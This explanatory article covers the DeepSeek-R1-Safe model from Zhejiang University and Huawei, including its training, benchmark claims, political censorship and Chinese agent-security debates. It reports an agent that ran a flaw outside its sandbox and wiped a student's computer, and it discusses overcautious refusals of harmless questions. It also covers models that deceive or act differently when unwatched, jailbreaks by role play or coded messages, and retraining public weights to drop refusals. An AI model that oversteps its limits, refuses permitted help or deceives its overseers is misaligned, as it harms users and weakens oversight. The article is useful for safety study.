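The School and Huawei released the language model DeepSeek-R1-Safe in September 2025, and anyone with enough computing power can download and test it. It is the School's most visible work on AI safety and also the most disputed, because its developers trained it to avoid politically sensitive topics as well as dangerous ones.

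### How the School and Huawei trained it

The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released the original DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate steps before giving an answer. DeepSeek published the model's weights, which lets other developers run it on their own machines and train it further. According to Reuters, DeepSeek had no apparent involvement in the safety-trained version, although its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University.

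In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the original model's developers rated its built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They warned that a jailbreak could produce plans for making explosives, and that R1's stronger reasoning could make such plans more workable. A separate risk control system made the model considerably safer, but a company that runs the downloaded weights presumably has to supply its own.

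The project's repository page, Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, describes four steps. The team first built a collection of safety examples in Chinese and English, based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". The examples contain annotated reasoning as well as a safe reply. If a user asks how to forge a doctor's note, the reasoning might be that the user wants to deceive an employer and that forgery is illegal. The reply would then refuse and perhaps explain how to get a real note. The reasoning needs its own training because a model like R1 can reveal harmful details in it before refusing.

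The next step was supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce such examples word by word. After that came reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The developers mention RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. The scores there usually come from another model that has learned to imitate people's judgements. In its standard form, RLHF tries to raise the average value of

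r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where x is the request, y is what the model writes, and r is the score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model now writes y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability before this stage began. The logarithm grows as the model drifts away from its earlier behaviour, and β sets how heavily the drift counts against it. With β too low, the model may learn to refuse nearly everything. With β too high, it hardly changes. The developers do not specify which version of the method they used.

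Finally, the team tested the model's safety and general ability, but Zhejiang University and Huawei give no scores on the repository page. The files listed there include a script for running the model but no training script or safety examples. Other researchers can therefore examine the finished model, but they cannot repeat the training from these files. Running the model takes at least eight of Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers, which few university groups have.

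### Ren at the launch

The fullest account of Ren's part is The AI Track's *Huawei and Zhejiang University Launch DeepSeek-R1-Safe at Huawei Connect 2025*, which was drafted with generative AI and checked by an editor. At Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai, Ren presented the training framework, which consisted of the safety examples, a method of "balanced" safety training, and the hardware and software that ran it. The article paraphrases Ren without quoting him. It calls him dean of the College, whereas the repository page credits the School and names no individuals. Ren was therefore one of the project's public representatives, but it is unclear who assembled the examples or ran the training.

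The project was partly a demonstration of Huawei's chips. Huawei said it had used 1,000 of its Ascend processors, and The AI Track reports a claim that this was China's first secure training of a trillion-parameter model on a "thousand-card" cluster. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so "trillion" overstates its size. Jackson (2025) calls the machines a "1,000-calorie cluster" in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*. This is probably a mistranslation from the launch announcement, because the Chinese 千卡 can mean either a thousand cards or a kilocalorie. Most of the press coverage seems to rest on that one announcement.

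Jackson also suggests that Huawei succeeded where DeepSeek had failed, because DeepSeek reportedly tried to build its next model on Huawei chips and had to go back to Nvidia's. This comparison overstates Huawei's achievement, because the School and Huawei started from DeepSeek's weights, and adjusting a finished model normally takes far less computing than building a new one. Their result does show that Ascend chips can handle further training of a very large model.

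### What goes into the 83%

According to Reuters, Huawei itself reported that the model was "nearly 100 percent successful" against common harmful requests. The success rate fell to 40% when the tester disguised the request, for example with role play or a coded message. Huawei put the model's overall defence at 83%, which was 8% to 15% better than competing models, including the original R1 and a model from Alibaba.

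The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of questions. If it is a plain average over all the test items, and the model stopped every undisguised request, then the share p of undisguised requests satisfies

100p + 40(1 − p) = 83

which gives p ≈ 0.72. About 72% of the items would have been undisguised. The same model would get quite different scores on other mixes.

| Share of undisguised requests | Overall success |
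|---|---|
| 90% | 94% |
| 72% | 83% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 20% | 52% |

Huawei may have calculated the figure differently, but any average of these two results has the same weakness. Most ordinary users never disguise a request, so for them 83% may be too pessimistic. For someone determined to get an answer, the 40% matters much more, because six in ten disguised requests got through and an attacker can try again. If three different disguises each had an independent 60% chance of working, at least one would work about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). The true figure is probably lower, since a model that has resisted one disguise may well resist the next, but it would still be well above 60% if the disguises differed much.

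The gain over other models is easier to interpret, although Huawei's wording is ambiguous. If "8% to 15%" means percentage points, the others scored between 68% and 75%, so they let through 25% to 32% of the harmful requests, compared with 17% for DeepSeek-R1-Safe. That is a real improvement, but the press reports give no separate result for the original R1 on disguised requests, so the training may have helped with jailbreaks a great deal or hardly at all.

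Huawei also reported that the model lost less than 1% of its performance. The AI Track names three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and C-Eval (similar to MMLU, but in Chinese). These are reasonable checks for serious damage, but they are not very demanding for a model like R1, whose main strengths are harder mathematics and programming. They also don't measure excessive caution. A model could do just as well in arithmetic as before and still refuse to tell a parent how much paracetamol is dangerous for a child. To find out how often this happens, the developers would need a set of harmless questions that sound harmful.

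The same gap affects a broader claim by Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University of China. He told Guangming Online in November 2026 that research had shown a model could become highly safe with no real loss of problem-solving ability (*安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得*). That may be true of exam questions, and Huawei's figures are consistent with it, but the loss to users also depends on which questions the model stops answering.

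Nobody appears to have published an independent test of DeepSeek-R1-Safe, and there is no sign of a later version. Another Chinese company has used the same name for a set of smaller safety-trained models, so results reported under that name may be for those models instead. Because the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Safe are public, anyone can also train it to stop refusing, a risk DeepSeek had warned about with the original model. The weight-freezing method that Ren's group proposed in 2026 would not prevent this.

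### What "safe" includes

Huawei tested 14 categories of harm, including toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to illegal activities. Reuters led its report with the political content and applied the "nearly 100 percent" figure to it, although Huawei gave that rate for harmful content in general. The distinction makes little practical difference, because if the categories were of equal size, a model that failed completely on one could score at most 93%. A score near 100% would therefore mean that it also blocked nearly all the political questions.

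The developers had a legal reason to include politics. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or split the country, and the same article covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee issued guidance that turned these rules into tests. Under it, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and at most 5% of those it ought to answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

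According to Jackson, the Cyberspace Administration of China has also checked companies' models by asking them about sensitive topics and about President Xi Jinping. Xinhua (2026) reports in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之二* that the amended Cybersecurity Law now applies to AI alongside the special rules for generated content.

These rules apply to public services, not to publishing a model's weights for research. But a bank or a city government that wants to offer a chatbot based on R1 has to make it comply. The strongest practical argument for DeepSeek-R1-Safe is that it does some of that work in advance. Its developers say it improves "safety and compliance", two separate words in the Chinese text. That description is more precise than the model's name, which mentions only safety. Chen Chun, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who spoke at the launch, presented the model as a benchmark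 for safe and trustworthy AI.

The main objection is that part of this is censorship, and for political questions that is accurate. Refusing to explain how to make a bomb protects people who might otherwise get hurt. It is much harder to name anyone protected when a chatbot refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and the person who asked doesn't get the history they were looking for. The legal argument explains why a Chinese company would want such refusals, but it does not make the discussion harmful.

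DeepSeek was already suppressing political answers before the School and Huawei added their training. Jackson cites an American report from April 2025 which found that it suppressed more than 85% of answers on human rights, democracy, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Other Chinese chatbots, such as Baidu's Ernie Bot, also refuse many political questions. The added training may have changed DeepSeek's handling of political questions less than the headlines implied.

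The mixture also makes the safety results less useful to other people. A hospital in Brazil might care a lot about dangerous medical advice and not at all about Chinese political rules, but the published score combines the two. Publishing a separate result for each of the 14 categories would solve most of this problem without requiring the developers to take a position on censorship.

### A smaller project at Tsinghua

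Five months before the School's model came out, a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing published *RealSafe-R1* (2025), which describes their safety training of models in the R1 family. The team had found that when a user asked R1 for help with something illegal, the model sometimes recognised the problem in its reasoning and then helped anyway. They concluded that R1 could already identify many harmful requests but lacked clear instructions about what to do next.

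They therefore told R1 explicitly to refuse harmful requests, had it generate 15,000 examples of reasoning that ended properly, and used these to train smaller models that DeepSeek had derived from R1. This takes little labor, since nobody has to write the examples by hand, but if R1 doesn't detect the harm in a request, its example will not teach the smaller models to refuse.

The School and Huawei worked on a far larger scale than the Tsinghua team. They trained the full R1, added reinforcement learning, and drew their examples from laws and official values. *RealSafe-R1-7B*, one of the Tsinghua models, has seven billion parameters, about a hundredth of the full R1. It runs on a single good graphics card, so other researchers can test it in an afternoon, which is a considerable advantage for a safety project. Its developers present it mainly as a defence against malicious requests, especially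 jailbreaks. The two teams used different tests, so their published results do not show which method works better.

### Ren on AI agents

Ren's clearest recent statement about AI risk concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Li (2026), in *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*, reported his remarks at a national computing congress in October 2026. Ren said agents were moving from exchanging text to operating in their surroundings, from single steps to long tasks, and from waiting for a user to running on their own. He said security problems were growing in four areas: identity and interaction, reasoning and planning, memory and data, and tools and execution.

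An agent that runs an online shop could have trouble in all four. It might accept orders from someone posing as the owner, or sell everything at a loss because it decides that is the quickest way to clear its stock. A false supplier address planted in its memory could misdirect deliveries for months, and the agent could pay a fraudulent invoice if it had access to the shop's bank account. Most of these problems involve an attacker, but selling the stock at a loss does not, so Ren's list can include AI safety as well as AI security.

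Other speakers at the congress discussed the control of AI in more depth. Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua, described a student who told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, an isolated environment. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data. This is a single anecdote, and the sandbox may have been badly set up, but no attacker was involved. Xiao Yajun, a security official at Huawei, called keeping agents within fixed limits the biggest current challenge. A speaker whom Li does not name proposed that an AI should never rewrite its own ultimate goals, approve its own upgrades, or extend its own resources or permissions.

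Wei Tao of Ant Group (Tao Wei in Western name order), who directed the Ant laboratory with Ren, said that security specialists never worry about how bad an agent is, because it is clever but naive and very easy to mislead. He saw the weak points as the databases and tools around the agent, which an attacker can use as a stepping stone, and the ambiguity of ordinary language, which makes it hard to state exactly what an agent may do.

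Dong Yinpeng, a Tsinghua researcher who works on both attacks and defences, has a different concern. DeepTech's July 2026 interview *对话清华董胤蓬* summarised his warning that the problem was spreading from people attacking models to models actively deceiving people. The two concerns call for different tests. A tester can check whether an agent is naive by hiding a malicious instruction in a web page and seeing whether the agent obeys it. A deceptive model might behave perfectly in that test, so the tester also has to check whether it behaves differently when it appears to believe that nobody is watching.

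Most of the School's published work fits Wei's picture better than Dong's. Hidden triggers, forged faces and disguised requests all involve a person who wants to misuse a system. Ren does not appear to have spoken publicly about models that deceive their developers, humans losing control of AI, or catastrophic risk, though he may have unpublished views on them. His known talks are about voice systems, data security, the training of DeepSeek-R1-Safe and, most recently, agents.

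### Where the School stands in China

Those larger risks are no longer a fringe subject in China. In July 2026, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua. The Chinese scientists most visible in international discussions of these risks work outside Zhejiang University, many of them at Tsinghua. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with the prominent Western AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

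The group's fifth meeting took place in London in April 2026. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, reports that the participants signed a joint warning. They expected that within a year, non-state actors with limited technical skill could have some cyberattack methods previously available only to states. They also called on governments to work together against the spread of techniques for misusing biology. The institute's account does not mention Ren. His background would suit the first topic well, since the School has spent years finding and repairing software flaws.

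Other institutions also work on policy. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state institute that produced the 2020 AI security framework, issued a report on AI governance in January 2026. Zeng has proposed that governments warn companies about hazards as a public service and that countries notify one another of serious AI incidents. The School has produced nothing comparable on international rules, though its testing project for Hangzhou could give the city the kind of warnings Zeng proposes.

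The School's advantage is in engineering. Few Chinese universities have safety-trained a model as large as R1 and also have a testing platform and long partnerships with the companies that would use both. These partnerships are not exclusive, however. In November 2026 Alibaba, which had opened its laboratory with Ren eight years earlier, set up an AI security centre with Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan.
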